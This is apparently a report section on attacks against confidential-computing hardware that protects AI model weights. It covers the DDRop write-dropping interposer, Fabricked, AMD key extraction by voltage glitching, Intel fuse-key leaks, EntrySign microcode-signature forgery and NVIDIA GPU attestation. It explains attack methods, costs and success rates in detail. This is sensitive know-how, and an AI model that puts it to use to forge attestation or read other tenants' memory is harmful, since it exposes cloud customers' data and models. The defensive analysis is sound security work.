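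### How DDRop makes a write disappear

Battering RAM's method doesn't work on DDR5. In DDR4, most address bits have their own wire, so an attacker can redirect an access by switching one wire. DDR5 sends commands and addresses over a smaller set of shared wires in successive steps. The same wire may carry part of a command and then part of an address, so holding it at a fixed value would also corrupt commands.

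The Battering RAM researchers still expected a more advanced interposer to work on DDR5, because its encryption has the same weakness. In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) described one that suppresses writes instead of altering addresses. The paper is due to be presented in November at CCS, a computer-security conference.

DDRop exploits a feature meant to catch transmission errors. With each command, the memory controller sends a parity bit that makes the total number of ones even. For the command 1011, which has three ones, the parity bit is 1. If interference flips one of these bits, the module counts an odd number of ones, discards the command and signals the error on an alert wire. The interposer causes such an error during a chosen write and blocks the alert. The module keeps its old contents, and the processor continues as though it had stored the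 new data.

When the processor later reads that address, it gets the old ciphertext, which decrypts correctly to the old value because the attacker has not altered the stored data. Only a freshness check would detect the missing write.

The interposer runs at DDR5's full speed, whereas the TEE.fail researchers had to slow the memory down, which an operator might notice. According to De Meulemeester and colleagues, the parts cost $159 per system in a batch of ten, excluding development and labour. An attacker also needs control of the hypervisor and BIOS, a level of access that confidential computing is supposed to withstand. Installing the interposer takes minutes, and the rest of the attack runs in software. The researchers have published the board designs, firmware and attack code.

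### From a lost write to another customer's memory

A virtual machine uses its own page numbers, and a page table translates each one into a physical location in the server's memory. Normally the hypervisor manages this table. Under TDX, the hypervisor is untrusted, so trusted firmware called the TDX module manages the table and keeps it encrypted with the virtual machine's own key.

The hypervisor still supplies the memory for the table. When it hands over a new page, the TDX module overwrites the page's old contents with empty entries. DDRop drops those writes, so the old contents stay and the TDX module treats them as a page table.

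The attacker can prepare those contents in advance. Suppose the attacker's own virtual machine previously filled the page with data in the format of page-table entries. The key and address haven't changed, so the data decrypts as the attacker wrote it. One entry might map the machine's page 5 to physical page 9,000, which belongs to another customer. The attacker's machine can then read and write physical page 9,000 through its own page 5. De Meulemeester and colleagues report that the method works every time and can reach any physical address.

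However, reaching a page doesn't reveal its plaintext. The attacker's machine decrypts page 9,000 with its own key, but the victim encrypted it with a different key, so the attacker sees only noise. What else the attacker can do depends on which of TDX's two integrity modes the server uses.

### What Intel's two modes check

The default is logical integrity, which combines AES-XTS with the owner bit. The bit records that some confidential virtual machine wrote a line, but not which one. The attacker's machine is also a confidential virtual machine, so it can write to the victim's memory without clearing the bit.

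The optional mode, cryptographic integrity, adds an authentication code to every line. Intel gives the code's length as 28 bits in some places and 29 in others. With 28 bits, a random code would match about once in 268 million tries. The processor uses a secret key to compute the code from the ciphertext, the tweak, the owner bit and a bit that marks corrupt data. The tweak depends on the physical address and the virtual machine's key, so the check fails if anyone moves a line or if one virtual machine reads what another wrote.

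| What the attacker does | Logical integrity | Cryptographic integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Reads a protected line from the hypervisor | Fixed pattern | Fixed pattern |
| Changes ciphertext on the wires | Accepted, decrypts to noise | Detected |
| Moves a line to another address | Accepted, decrypts to noise | Detected |
| Overwrites one virtual machine's line from another | Accepted, decrypts to noise | Detected |
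| Leaves an old line in place by dropping a write | Accepted, decrypts to the old value | Accepted, decrypts to the old value |

The code doesn't cover a version number or counter, so when DDRop drops a write, the old ciphertext and its old code stay in memory and still match. Cryptographic integrity therefore can't stop DDRop from planting a false page table, though it limits how the attacker can use one.

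### Switching on a victim's debug mode

TDX has a debug mode, switched off on production machines, that lets the hypervisor read a virtual machine's memory as plaintext. The flag that controls it is in each virtual machine's control structure, which the TDX module keeps in encrypted memory. Google had already listed control structures in memory supplied by the hypervisor as a target for corruption in its 2023 security review of TDX.

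Using the false page table, the attacker's machine overwrites the part of the victim's control structure that holds the debug bit. The processor encrypts this write under the attacker's key but later decrypts it under the victim's, which gives random bits. Each attempt therefore has a 50% chance of turning the debug bit on. If the attempts are independent, at least one in five succeeds about 97% of the time.

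Once the flag is on, the hypervisor dumps the victim's memory through the debug interface. The attacker then restores the original control structure to hide the change. AES-XTS makes this possible without the victim's key. If C is the original ciphertext, and D_A and E_A are decryption and encryption under the attacker's key at that address, the attacker's machine reads D_A(C). Writing the same value back gives

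`E_A(D_A(C)) = C`

so the original ciphertext returns exactly. The victim continues running, and its attestation status is unchanged.

The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) notes that the researchers demonstrated this only under logical integrity. With cryptographic integrity, the false write would carry a code made for the attacker's machine, so the check would fail when the TDX module read it. The attacker could probably still crash the victim but could not put it into debug mode this way.

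### Forging a launch measurement

In the other case study, the attacker starts their own virtual machine with a backdoor. The machine's control structure contains its launch measurement, TDX's counterpart to AMD's launch digest. The attacker uses the false page table to replace this measurement with that of a legitimate workload. When the machine requests an attestation report, the TDX module supplies a valid one containing the false measurement.

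Cryptographic integrity doesn't prevent this. The machine's control structure and its other private memory use the same key, so the processor encrypts the false measurement properly and gives it a valid code. Requiring cryptographic integrity would protect a customer from the debug attack, but the customer could still send a model key to the backdoored machine.

Unlike someone with a stolen certification key, the attacker can forge reports only from machines that have an interposer, because no secret key leaves the processor. But DDRop also undermines Intel's advice that owners identify their machines by certificate. If an insider installs the interposer in a cloud provider's server, the certificate correctly identifies the server as the provider's, but the report is still false.

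### What dropped writes do to SEV-SNP

SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* describes the effect on AMD as more limited. De Meulemeester and colleagues can make an AMD virtual machine use old data, but they claim forged attestation only for TDX. The attack uses the interfaces through which a hypervisor moves protected memory, so it doesn't require a bug in the software inside the virtual machine. The harm depends on what the old data controls. For example, if a program had just withdrawn someone's access, the old data might restore it.

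| Attack | What the attacker changes | Hardware cost | Server SGX | TDX | SEV-SNP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | The module's reported size | About $10 | Blocked | Blocked | Replayed data, forged reports |
| Battering RAM | Addresses on DDR4 wires | About $50 | Enclave plaintext | Not directly applicable | Forged reports |
| DDRop | Write commands on DDR5 wires | $159 | Old data | Debug mode, forged reports | Old data |

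AMD's design can still fail badly when writes are lost, despite the narrower result. Fabricked, an attack that ETH Zurich researchers disclosed in April 2026, caused such a loss using only software. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* explains that a malicious BIOS misrouted the secure processor's traffic inside the CPU, so the writes meant to set up the Reverse Map Table were lost. SEV-SNP still reported a successful start. The researchers could then read and write any virtual machine's memory, switch on debug mode and forge reports, with a 100% success rate.

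AMD could fix Fabricked because the fault was in how its processors route traffic. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists firmware for four series of EPYC server processors, along with the minimum security version that an attestation report should show. A verifier can reject unpatched machines by checking that version, but the check cannot detect an interposer on the memory wires.

*Mior* (2026) describes another way to misroute the traffic, in which a malicious hypervisor redirects the secure processor's reads and writes to a device that the attacker controls. The device satisfies the secure processor's checks, but the table in memory stays uninitialised. Two other attacks exploit the processor's caches to substitute old data for new, and neither needs an interposer. *CacheWarp* discards a virtual machine's recent changes before they reach memory. AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access*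 describes how a hypervisor can make the secure processor copy outdated pages from memory while newer data is still in the cache.

### The makers' replies

Intel and AMD replied that DDRop is outside their threat models because it requires physical access, the same position they had taken on Battering RAM. AMD declined to release mitigations for Battering RAM (*SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, 2025), and Intel decided not to assign it a number in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

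De Meulemeester and colleagues list people who might get that access: technicians and contractors who can reach the racks, anyone who tampers with hardware in the supply chain, and authorities who compel access by law.

AMD has sometimes fixed problems that it considers out of scope. *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, published by AMD, records that the company supplied firmware against a different physical attack, which could let someone run their own code on its secure processor. For DDRop, SC Media reports that the researchers don't consider a simple software patch feasible.

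Intel recommends cryptographic integrity as a defense against Battering RAM. This feature is available on 5th-generation Xeon processors and on Xeon 6 processors with performance cores, but according to Intel's notice on TEE.fail, Battering RAM was specific to 3rd-generation Xeon servers. The owner of an affected server would therefore have to replace it to follow Intel's advice.

### What better protection would cost

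Cryptographic integrity uses no extra bandwidth and reserves no ordinary memory, because the processor stores each authentication code in memory that normally holds error-correcting data. This leaves less space for error correction, which makes the server less reliable. In a large data centre, where memory errors happen regularly, an operator might prefer to keep the error correction.

Ensuring freshness adds more overhead, because a counter tree like client SGX's needs extra memory accesses. *SecDDR* (2022) proposes protecting the connection between the processor and memory instead. The processor encrypts each line's authentication code before sending it, so an attacker on the wires never sees a line with a plaintext code to replay later.

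*SecDDR* also identifies a weakness in encrypting only the codes. An attacker could alter the command and address signals to send a write to the wrong place, leaving the old data and its matching code at the original address. DDRop produces the same result by cancelling the write, so the principle was published four years before the attack.

A complete defence therefore has to protect commands as well as data. If the processor and the memory module both counted their messages and included the count in a cryptographic check, the counts would no longer match after a dropped write. Existing modules have no keys or cipher circuits, so module makers would have to add both, and customers would have to trust the new modules.

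Protecting only page tables and control structures with a tree might be a partial defence. A page table uses eight bytes for each 4 KB page, so the tables for 1 TB of memory take up about 2 GB. With eight branches per level, a tree over 2 GB needs nine levels, compared with twelve for the whole terabyte. This rough estimate suggests that the smaller tree would add less overhead. It would block the attacks in both TDX case studies, but DDRop could still make a virtual machine use its own old data.

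### What follows for an attached GPU

Neither TDX case study includes a GPU, so the effects on a GPU are inferred. DDRop doesn't reach the GPU's own memory, because the interposer fits into a socket for the CPU's memory modules. The GPU is still exposed because it trusts the virtual machine that controls it.

If an attacker switched on that machine's debug mode, the hypervisor could read any prompts and weights in the machine's memory, as well as the session keys the machine shares with the GPU. With those keys, the attacker could decrypt recordings of earlier traffic through the bounce buffer. In configurations that cannot replace session keys automatically, one set of keys might encrypt all traffic since the virtual machine started, including the loading of the model.

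Even if the server used cryptographic integrity, an attacker with a forged launch measurement could connect a genuine GPU to a backdoored virtual machine, and both attestation reports would pass. Adding the virtual machine's identity to the GPU's report would stop the borrowed reports used in TEE.fail but not this attack, because the GPU would in fact be connected to that machine, and the machine's identity would be false.

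Dropped writes might also break the encryption between the virtual machine and the GPU. The GPU driver numbers each AES-GCM message using a counter kept in the virtual machine's memory. If the interposer dropped the write that saved a new count, and the driver later read the old one, the driver would encrypt two messages with the same number. The GPU would reject the second message because its own count had advanced, but the hypervisor could already have copied both ciphertexts from the bounce buffer and cancelled out the keystream. Cryptographic integrity wouldn't prevent this, since the old count would still match its authentication code. The attacker would have to force the count out of the processor's cache at the right moment, and it is unknown whether that is practical.

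An attacker could also drop data coming back from the GPU. AMD (2026) lists a flaw that could let a privileged attacker on the host selectively drop writes made by direct memory access, which devices use to transfer data to memory. With a bounce buffer, the driver would detect a missing message because the next message's number wouldn't match its count. If the GPU wrote directly into the virtual machine's private memory, as TDISP allows, PCIe encryption would protect the data only as far as the CPU. An interposer could still drop the final write to the memory module, and the virtual machine would read the old data.

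## Extracting a chip's own secrets: AMD's secure processor and Intel's fuse keys

An attacker using DDRop needs an interposer in every machine that issues a false report, but someone who extracts the secrets in a chip's fuses can use any computer to sign reports. Researchers have attacked AMD's and Intel's hardware roots of trust to get those secrets. They have also found two ways to defeat AMD's protection without extracting any chip's secrets.

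### AMD's secure processor

Each AMD server processor contains a second, much smaller processor called the Secure Processor, an Arm core with its own memory. It starts before the main cores, creates the memory key for each confidential virtual machine, measures the machine's initial contents and signs its attestation reports. The hypervisor can send it requests but can't read its memory.

AMD's secure processor first runs a bootloader in read-only memory (ROM), which AMD can't change after manufacture. The rest of the processor's firmware is in a flash chip on the motherboard, next to the BIOS. The server's owner can overwrite this firmware, so the bootloader has to check it before running it. The bootloader loads an AMD public key from the flash chip, compares the key's hash with a value stored in the ROM, and uses the key to verify the signature on a small operating system. The operating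 system then loads the SEV firmware, which manages the virtual machines' keys and reports. An attacker who gets their own code accepted early in this sequence can read the secrets that the later steps use.

### A signing key that lasted as long as the chip

In the original SEV, each processor had a single chip endorsement key (CEK), a device identity key that the firmware computed from 32 secret bytes in the fuses. AMD's key server supplied the matching certificate. The key stayed the same for the life of the processor.

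Buhren, Werling and Seifert (2019), in *Insecure Until Proven Updated*, extracted the CEKs of three first-generation (Naples) EPYC processors. A flaw in how the secure processor's operating system verified signatures let them load modified SEV firmware that could read all of the secure processor's memory. An attacker would not always need physical access, because some motherboards accept modified firmware through their normal update mechanism. To prove they had the keys, they published a signature that anyone can check against AMD's certificates.

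AMD had already fixed the flaw, but the ROM still accepted older firmware because AMD had signed it with the same key. An attacker could reinstall a flawed version, extract the CEK, then return to the latest version. AMD told Buhren and colleagues that it could change a fuse setting to make processors reject the old signing key. They examined ten firmware files from five motherboard makers and found no sign that AMD had done so. Even if it had, a stolen CEK would have remained valid, because the CEK didn't depend on the firmware version.

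With one stolen CEK, a cloud provider could run customers' virtual machines without encryption and still pass attestation. Buhren and colleagues suggest that a provider might do this for profit. Hosts can save memory by storing identical pages from several virtual machines only once, but encryption prevents this. A dishonest provider could charge extra for SEV but leave it off to use less memory.

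A stolen CEK also threatened virtual machines on servers without the flaw. SEV lets an operator move a running virtual machine to another server. The first server's secure processor checks the destination's CEK and then encrypts the memory for that destination. If the customer's policy allowed such moves, an administrator with a CEK from any other chip could pose as the destination and decrypt the virtual machine's memory.

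Buhren and colleagues proposed deriving the key from the firmware versions as well as the fused secret, so that a security update would give the processor a new key.

### A key for each firmware version

AMD adopted a similar scheme for SEV-SNP, which it introduced with its Zen 3 processors. The attestation key is called the versioned chip endorsement key (VCEK). The secure processor derives it from a secret in the fuses and the version numbers of several components, including the SEV firmware and the main cores' microcode. A customer requests the certificate for a particular chip and set of versions from AMD's key server.

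The derivation uses SHA-384, a hash function that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. For a single component with versions from 0 to 255, the secure processor starts with a secret s₂₅₅ and hashes it once for each step down:

`s_254 = H(s_255),  s_253 = H(s_254),  …,  s_3 = H(s_4)`

The secret for version 3, s₃, therefore takes 252 hashes to reach. Suppose version 3 has a flaw that lets an attacker steal s₃. Hashing it once more gives s₂, the secret for version 2, but getting s₄ would require reversing the hash. AMD can fix the flaw in version 4, and a verifier that requires version 4 will then reject every report the attacker can sign.

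The chain runs from newer versions to older ones because AMD lets operators report an older version for compatibility, and newer firmware must therefore be able to compute older keys. In the full scheme, the secure processor hashes the result for one component again and uses that hash as the starting point for the next, so the final key depends on all the version numbers.

### Glitching the boot check

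This scheme works only if the ROM gives each secret to the right firmware. Buhren and Krachenfels (2021), in *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, got around it with voltage glitching, a form of fault injection. They briefly lowered the secure processor's supply voltage while the ROM was checking the public key. Most attempts failed, and they reset the machine after each failure. Occasionally the glitch made the ROM accept their own public key, and the secure processor then ran firmware they had signed.

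The equipment was a microcontroller costing about $30 and a flash programmer costing about $12. The researchers tested one processor from each of the three generations that supported SEV at the time.

| Processor | Generation | Successes with tuned settings | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPYC 7281 | Zen 1 | 36 in 18,309 attempts | 0.197% |
| EPYC 7272 | Zen 2 | 6 in 3,467 attempts | 0.173% |
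| EPYC 72F3 | Zen 3 | 6 in 4,653 attempts | 0.129% |

Each attempt took about three seconds. Buhren and Krachenfels report average waits for a success of 13.5 minutes on Zen 1 and 46.5 minutes on Zen 3. The rates in the table imply about 27 and 41 minutes, but either way the average is under an hour. On each processor, they got their first success after less than six hours of searching for suitable settings. The low success rate hardly matters, because a failure requires only a restart and one success is enough to extract the secrets.

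The attack didn't depend on a software bug. Buhren and Krachenfels extracted the secrets used to derive the CEKs of all three processors and the VCEK of the Zen 3 processor. On a Zen 2 system, they also installed SEV firmware that ignored the customer's ban on debugging and decrypted a virtual machine's memory on request. The virtual machine would still have passed attestation, because the measurement covers the virtual machine's initial contents and not the SEV firmware.

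AMD acknowledged the findings but gave no official statement on the attack.

### Why a firmware update does not restore trust

The first version number in the chain is in the header of the operating system on the flash chip. Normally AMD's signature covers that header, so nobody else can change the number. After a successful glitch, the ROM checks the attacker's signature instead, so the attacker can write any number. Buhren and Krachenfels wrote 255, the highest possible.

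The ROM then released two secrets from the top of the chain. One was s₂₅₄, from which the keys for every version of the first component below 255 can be derived. The other was the starting point for the remaining components when the first is at version 255. Together they are enough to derive every VCEK the chip can have.

Suppose AMD responds by releasing version 5 and telling verifiers to reject anything older. A genuine processor computes s₅ by hashing s₂₅₅ 250 times, and the attacker gets the same value by hashing s₂₅₄ 249 times. Because the chip is genuine, AMD's key server supplies a certificate for it at version 5, and the attacker's forged reports pass verification. The attacker can compute the key for version 6 with 248 hashes, and for any later version up to 254 in the same way.

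The thief who stole s₃ could not go beyond version 3 because firmware at that version never receives anything higher in the chain. The glitch removed this limit by letting the attacker choose the version number.

An update can't stop future glitches either, because the vulnerable check is in the ROM. Buhren and Krachenfels suggest that new processors could detect sudden voltage drops or repeat important checks, though they warn that some glitches might still get through. They also propose deriving the keys from a hash of the firmware instead of from its version number. An attacker's firmware would have a different hash, so the secrets it received wouldn't match any valid certificate. But even an update unrelated to security would change the keys, and newer firmware could no longer compute the keys for older versions.

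Buhren and Krachenfels concluded that SEV's attestation was broken on Zen 1, Zen 2 and Zen 3. Zen 4 and Zen 5 came out after their tests, so the result doesn't cover them.

### Intel's two root keys

Intel processors with SGX hold two root keys in their fuses. Mithril Security's *Another Intel SGX Security Flaw?* explains that the root provisioning key enables remote attestation, while the root sealing key enables sealing. An enclave seals data by encrypting it for storage so that only the same processor can decrypt it later.

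Intel keeps a copy of only one of the fuse keys, the root provisioning key, which it needs to issue certificates. According to Morphisms' *Key Derivation*, Intel generates this key in a secure offline facility and stores it in a database. Intel states that it removes all traces of the root sealing key from its systems after burning it into the fuses, but customers can't inspect those systems to verify this.

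A break-in at Intel could therefore expose the provisioning keys of many processors, but it should not expose their sealing keys. Intel also cannot recover the data a processor's enclaves sealed if that processor fails. A thief could use a processor's provisioning key to derive the keys that support its attestation, including the certification key that TEE.fail extracted by another method, and could use its sealing key to try to decrypt its sealed data.

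Intel also encrypts secrets before putting them in the fuses. *Last barrier destroyed, or compromise of Fuse Encryption Key*, by the Russian security company Positive Technologies, describes this process for the fuses that serve Intel's management engine, a separate security controller. Intel encrypts the values as soon as it generates them, which protects them on the way to the factory and from anyone who later reads the fuses of a working chip. The processor has to decrypt the values to use them, so it needs access to a decryption key. Positive Technologies reports that this key had been compromised too.

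### Fuse keys from low-power Intel chips

On 26 August 2024, Mark Ermolov of Positive Technologies announced that he had extracted the root provisioning key from an Intel processor. He said the root sealing key was "also compromised" and that the two keys together were SGX's root of trust. heise online's *Intel encryption technology SGX* reports that the extraction took him several years and considers its practical significance small.

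Intel (2024) replied three days later that the researchers had physical access to machines that lacked its latest fixes and the recommended write protection for the flash memory. They had used vulnerabilities dating as far back as 2017 to put the processor in what Intel calls an unlocked state. Intel said these vulnerabilities affect only four processor families, two of which, Gemini Lake and Gemini Lake Refresh, support SGX. Both are low-power chips sold under the Pentium Silver and Celeron names.

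Intel also said the extracted key was still encrypted and, even if someone broke the encryption, would apply only to the machine it came from. Mithril Security agreed that SGX's security was unaffected, crediting its several layers of defence.

The encryption may no longer offer much protection. On 31 March 2026, a researcher from Positive Technologies announced that he had extracted the "Global Wrapping Key" from a Gemini Lake machine. Intel (2026) describes this as the key that decrypts the device-specific SGX key. If the claim is correct, someone with the wrapping key and a chip's encrypted SGX key can decrypt that SGX key. In its notice on the new claim, Intel does not repeat the argument that encryption protects the extracted key.

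The name suggests that many chips share the wrapping key, and Intel lists both Gemini Lake families as potentially affected. Each chip still has its own SGX key, so an attacker would have to extract the encrypted key from every chip they wanted to impersonate. But they could forge attestation with the key from just one chip that the verifier accepts.

Intel has not announced that it revoked the affected processors' certificates. It said its attestation service would refer to an updated security advisory for these processors. A later Intel post describes the changes for the first affected model as "informational". Verifiers probably have to decide for themselves whether to reject a machine with one of these processors.

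Ermolov's claims concern low-power chips, and neither Intel notice mentions a forged report made with the extracted keys. Nobody has publicly shown that the method works on a Xeon server processor. Xeons also keep root secrets in fuses, so a similar extraction is conceivable, but an attacker would first have to unlock the Xeon and then decrypt its fuse values. Intel says no other processors are affected and TDX is safe from these attacks. TEE.fail is stronger evidence about servers, because Chuang and colleagues extracted a certification key from a current Xeon without reading its fuses.

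### EntrySign: a signature check that anyone could satisfy

Microcode is a layer of code inside the main cores that controls how they carry out a program's instructions. AMD fixes bugs by issuing microcode patches, which the processor loads at startup. Someone who can load their own microcode can change how the processor behaves, so the processor is supposed to accept only patches signed by AMD.

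In 2025, Google's researchers disclosed EntrySign, a flaw in this check. Solar Designer (2025) quotes their explanation in a mailing-list post, *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability*. To verify a patch, the processor first hashes the public key supplied with it to confirm that the key is AMD's. It then hashes the patch and checks the result against the signature. A secure hash function makes it infeasible to find two inputs with the same output. AMD used AES-CMAC for both hashes, but CMAC doesn't guarantee this against someone who knows the CMAC key.

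CMAC is a message authentication code, meant for two parties who share a secret key. It divides a message into 16-byte blocks M₁, M₂ and so on, starts with X₀ = 0, and computes

`X_i = E_K(X_(i−1) ⊕ M_i)`

The last value, after a small adjustment to the final block, is the output. Someone who knows K can also run AES in reverse. Suppose the genuine patch gives X₂ after two blocks. An attacker replaces the first block with a different one, which gives X₁′ instead of X₁, and then chooses the second block to be

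`M_2′ = D_K(X_2) ⊕ X_1′`

where D_K is decryption. At the next step, the two copies of X₁′ cancel, and encrypting D_K(X₂) gives X₂ again. If the remaining blocks are unchanged, so is the final output, and AMD's genuine signature now fits the altered patch. Google's researchers forged both public keys and patches that passed the check.

Every processor needs K to check patches, so extracting it from any one would break the check on all others that share it. AMD made this even easier by using an example key printed in NIST's publication on CMAC. Google's researchers recognized the key from an old Zen 1 processor and noticed that AMD had reused it until at least Zen 4. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) lists processors from Zen 1 through Zen 5 as affected.

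Solar Designer argued later in the thread that the real mistake was using CMAC without understanding its properties, rather than choosing the example key that attracted attention. HMAC, a keyed code built on a secure hash function, would have been no weaker than that hash function even with a published key. Google's researchers likewise blamed CMAC and warned that a key in every processor would not stay secret forever. A secret key would have delayed an attack without making the check secure.

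Exploiting EntrySign requires high privileges on the server, which a cloud operator has, but no physical access. AMD rated the flaw high severity and said it could remove SEV's protection from a confidential virtual machine.

Google reported the flaw to AMD in September 2024, and AMD gave its customers a confidential fix in December. The motherboard maker ASUS accidentally revealed the fix in January 2025, before Google and AMD disclosed the flaw in February. The fix replaces CMAC with a custom secure hash function. It also updates the secure processor, which now installs the new check before the main cores can load a tampered patch.

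A complete fix requires a BIOS update from the server's maker, because an operating-system update comes too late in startup. AMD says a confidential virtual machine can verify through attestation that the fix is in place. This works because EntrySign did not expose the fused secret from which the secure processor derives its VCEK. Once a server has the fix, an attacker can no longer use the old CMAC key to load microcode.

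### Fabricked: a genuine signature on a false report

An attacker using Fabricked does not extract the chip's secrets either, but makes the secure processor sign a false report. *FABRICKED*, by Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, explains how a malicious BIOS could misroute the secure processor's writes. AMD's server processors consist of several dies connected by its Infinity Fabric. Routing rules in the fabric determine whether a request for a given address goes to memory or to a device.

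The secure processor sets the memory rules and locks them before the main cores start. The BIOS sets the device rules and is then supposed to ask the secure processor to lock them. AMD doesn't trust the BIOS in SEV-SNP, yet the secure processor never checked that the device rules were locked. Schlüter and colleagues modified the BIOS to skip the request, which let the operating system change the device rules later.

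This was dangerous even though SEV-SNP doesn't use device addresses for anything important, because the fabric checked the device rules first when the secure processor accessed memory. It used only the memory rules for the main cores. Schlüter and colleagues added a device rule that covered the addresses of the Reverse Map Table, which records who owns each page of memory. When the secure processor tried to set up the table, its requests went to an address with no device behind it, and the fabric discarded them.

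The table therefore kept whatever the hypervisor had put there. Some of its entries protect the memory that holds the table itself, so by controlling them the hypervisor could keep changing the table after SEV-SNP had started.

To forge a report, they replaced a modified virtual machine's encrypted launch digest with one copied from a legitimate virtual machine, as Battering RAM had done with an interposer. The secure processor then signed the false report with its genuine VCEK.

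They also switched on debug mode by overwriting the encrypted block that contains the debug bit. As with DDRop, each attempt had a 50% chance of success. Over 1,006 trials, they needed 1.97 attempts and 1.59 milliseconds on average.

AMD couldn't dismiss Fabricked as a physical attack, because AMD's own slides, *AMD SEV-SNP Attestation* (Powell, 2022), had listed misconfiguring the platform among the things an untrusted cloud provider can do. Schlüter and colleagues reported the flaw in August 2025, and AMD has since released firmware for it.

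Firmware can stop the attack by making sure the device rules are locked before SEV-SNP starts and then checking them for overlaps with protected memory. Schlüter and colleagues could not determine whether changing the fabric's routing order would require new hardware. They tested only a Zen 5 processor because they had no suitable motherboard for Zen 3 or Zen 4.

### Which failures a patch can repair

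A patch can replace faulty code, but it can't make an attacker forget a secret.

| Failure | What the attacker gets | Who is exposed | What an update can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD firmware flaw (2019) | One chip's CEK | The Naples series | Fix the flaw, but old firmware still loads and stolen keys stay valid |
| Voltage glitching (2021) | One chip's CEK and VCEK secrets | Zen 1 to Zen 3 | Neither fix the ROM nor replace the secrets |
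| Intel fuse-key claim (2024) | One chip's encrypted root keys | Gemini Lake families | Block the known route, but not recover stolen keys |
| Intel wrapping-key claim (2026) | A key that apparently many chips share | Gemini Lake families | Block the known route, but not recover the key |
| EntrySign (2025) | The ability to load altered microcode | Zen 1 to Zen 5 | Replace the check and let customers verify it |
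| Fabricked (2026) | False reports from the misconfigured server | Processors with unpatched firmware | Check the lock and let customers verify the version |

Voltage glitching extracts secrets from only one chip at a time, but one chip's secrets are enough to fool a verifier that accepts every genuine Zen 3 processor. An attacker with those secrets could probably also combine a forged AMD report with a genuine report from a GPU elsewhere, as TEE.fail did with a forged Intel quote. Nobody appears to have demonstrated this with AMD's keys.

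AMD has a different root key for each Zen generation, so a model owner can reject every report from Zen 3 and earlier. This would also exclude many uncompromised servers. An owner who wants to keep using them can accept only chips whose identifiers appear on a list from the cloud provider. An attacker would then need the secrets of a chip on that list, and buying just any Zen 3 processor would not be enough.

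## The GPU's identity key and NVIDIA's signing keys

A list of accepted processors covers only a server's CPUs, so a model's owner also has to decide which GPUs to accept. That decision depends on a private key stored in each GPU's fuses and on several keys that NVIDIA keeps.

### From the fuses to a signed report

NVIDIA states in a post on its Blackwell GPUs that software, firmware and the host never have access to the identity key in the fuses. Gu and colleagues intercepted calls in NVIDIA's driver and attestation tools and found that the key's certificate is part of a chain of five certificates.

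| Certificate | Key that signs it | What it identifies |
|---|---|---|
| Root | NVIDIA's root key | NVIDIA's root authority |
| Model | NVIDIA's root key | The GPU model |
| Provisioner | The model authority's key | The authority that certifies individual GPUs |
| Device identity | The provisioner's key | One GPU |
| Attestation | That GPU's identity key | The key that signs the GPU's reports |

The GPU supplies the last two certificates and the driver supplies the other three. A compromised driver could supply a false root certificate, so the verifier replaces the driver's root certificate with its own copy.

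On Hopper, the Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts first. Its boot ROM checks the signature on its firmware, and on some boards a separate Microchip controller checks it too. The driver then puts the first firmware for the GPU's control processor in ordinary host memory and sends the FSP a message with the address, hashes, public keys and signature. The FSP copies the firmware before checking the signature, so the host can't swap in a different version after the check. This first firmware then loads and checks the larger program that manages the GPU.

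It is unclear which processor handles the identity key. In NVIDIA's patents, the security processor SEC2 handles attestation, but in an NVIDIA talk, the FSP handled it. Gu and colleagues think the difference doesn't matter for security because both processors are inside the trusted boundary. However, a firmware flaw would be much more serious in the processor that can use the key, so judging what a flaw would expose requires knowing which processor that is.

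As the GPU boots, it records measurements of its hardware and software, including the fuses that enable debugging or revoke old firmware, the signatures of the loaded firmware, and the state of the firewalls (Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, 2023, *Hopper Confidential Computing*). The attestation report holds 64 measurement records and the driver and firmware versions, all signed with the attestation key.

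The report also records whether confidential mode is off, on or in its developer version. The hypervisor chooses the mode before the GPU boots, so the customer can't assume it chose the right one. In developer mode the driver follows the same steps as in confidential mode, but Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud list the protections as off. A verifier that doesn't check the mode could therefore approve an unprotected GPU.

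### What the verifier checks

A customer can send the report to NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service or run a verifier locally. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the results of the checks. The verifier checks the random number, the signature, and whether the firmware identifier in the attestation certificate matches the one in the report. It also records whether the GPU's debugging features are on.

The verifier compares the measurements with reference values. According to NVIDIA's *Introduction* to the service that distributes them, these values come from the same build process as the driver and the VBIOS, the firmware in the GPU's flash memory. The verifier downloads the reference files for the versions named in the report and checks NVIDIA's signature on them before using them.

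The verifier also checks the certificates against NVIDIA's revocation service, which lists each one as good, revoked or unknown. The service has covered the H100 since July 2023, according to NVIDIA's *Releases*. According to Gu and colleagues, this check starts with the device identity certificate, so it apparently skips the attestation certificate, which the GPU makes itself. NVIDIA can therefore revoke a whole GPU, but apparently not a single attestation key.

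NVIDIA can also put a certificate on hold, which in the usual certificate standard is a revocation that the issuer can later lift. While a certificate is on hold, the verifier produces a warning, and the customer has to decide whether to continue.

A local verifier still depends on NVIDIA. Intel notes that when its attestation service checks GPUs with a local verifier, it gets the reference values and revocation data from NVIDIA. NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes a product that stores copies of this data on the customer's premises, including at sites with no internet connection.

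Stored answers can be out of date. NVIDIA's *OCSP Client* lets a verifier keep an answer only until a time limit set by the user runs out or the next update is scheduled, whichever comes first. If the time limit is a day, a revoked GPU could pass for up to another day. A malicious host could also record a "good" answer and replay it after NVIDIA revoked the certificate. To prevent this, the verifier can put a fresh random number in its query and check that the answer contains it. The sample query in NVIDIA's *API Documentation* turns off both this protection and the check of the answer's signature, so a real verifier that used it could accept false answers.

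Revocation also can't take back a key that the owner has already sent. NVIDIA says attestation typically happens once, at startup. A server that received the model key on Monday could keep running after NVIDIA revoked its GPU's certificate on Tuesday, until something made it attest again.

### A repaired GPU that failed attestation

A genuine GPU can fail attestation without any attack. Some Hopper GPUs develop faults in their HBM3 memory. To avoid replacing these GPUs, NVIDIA permanently disables the faulty memory channels by programming fuses during diagnosis. The GPU then works normally, but its measurements have changed, which can make attestation fail.

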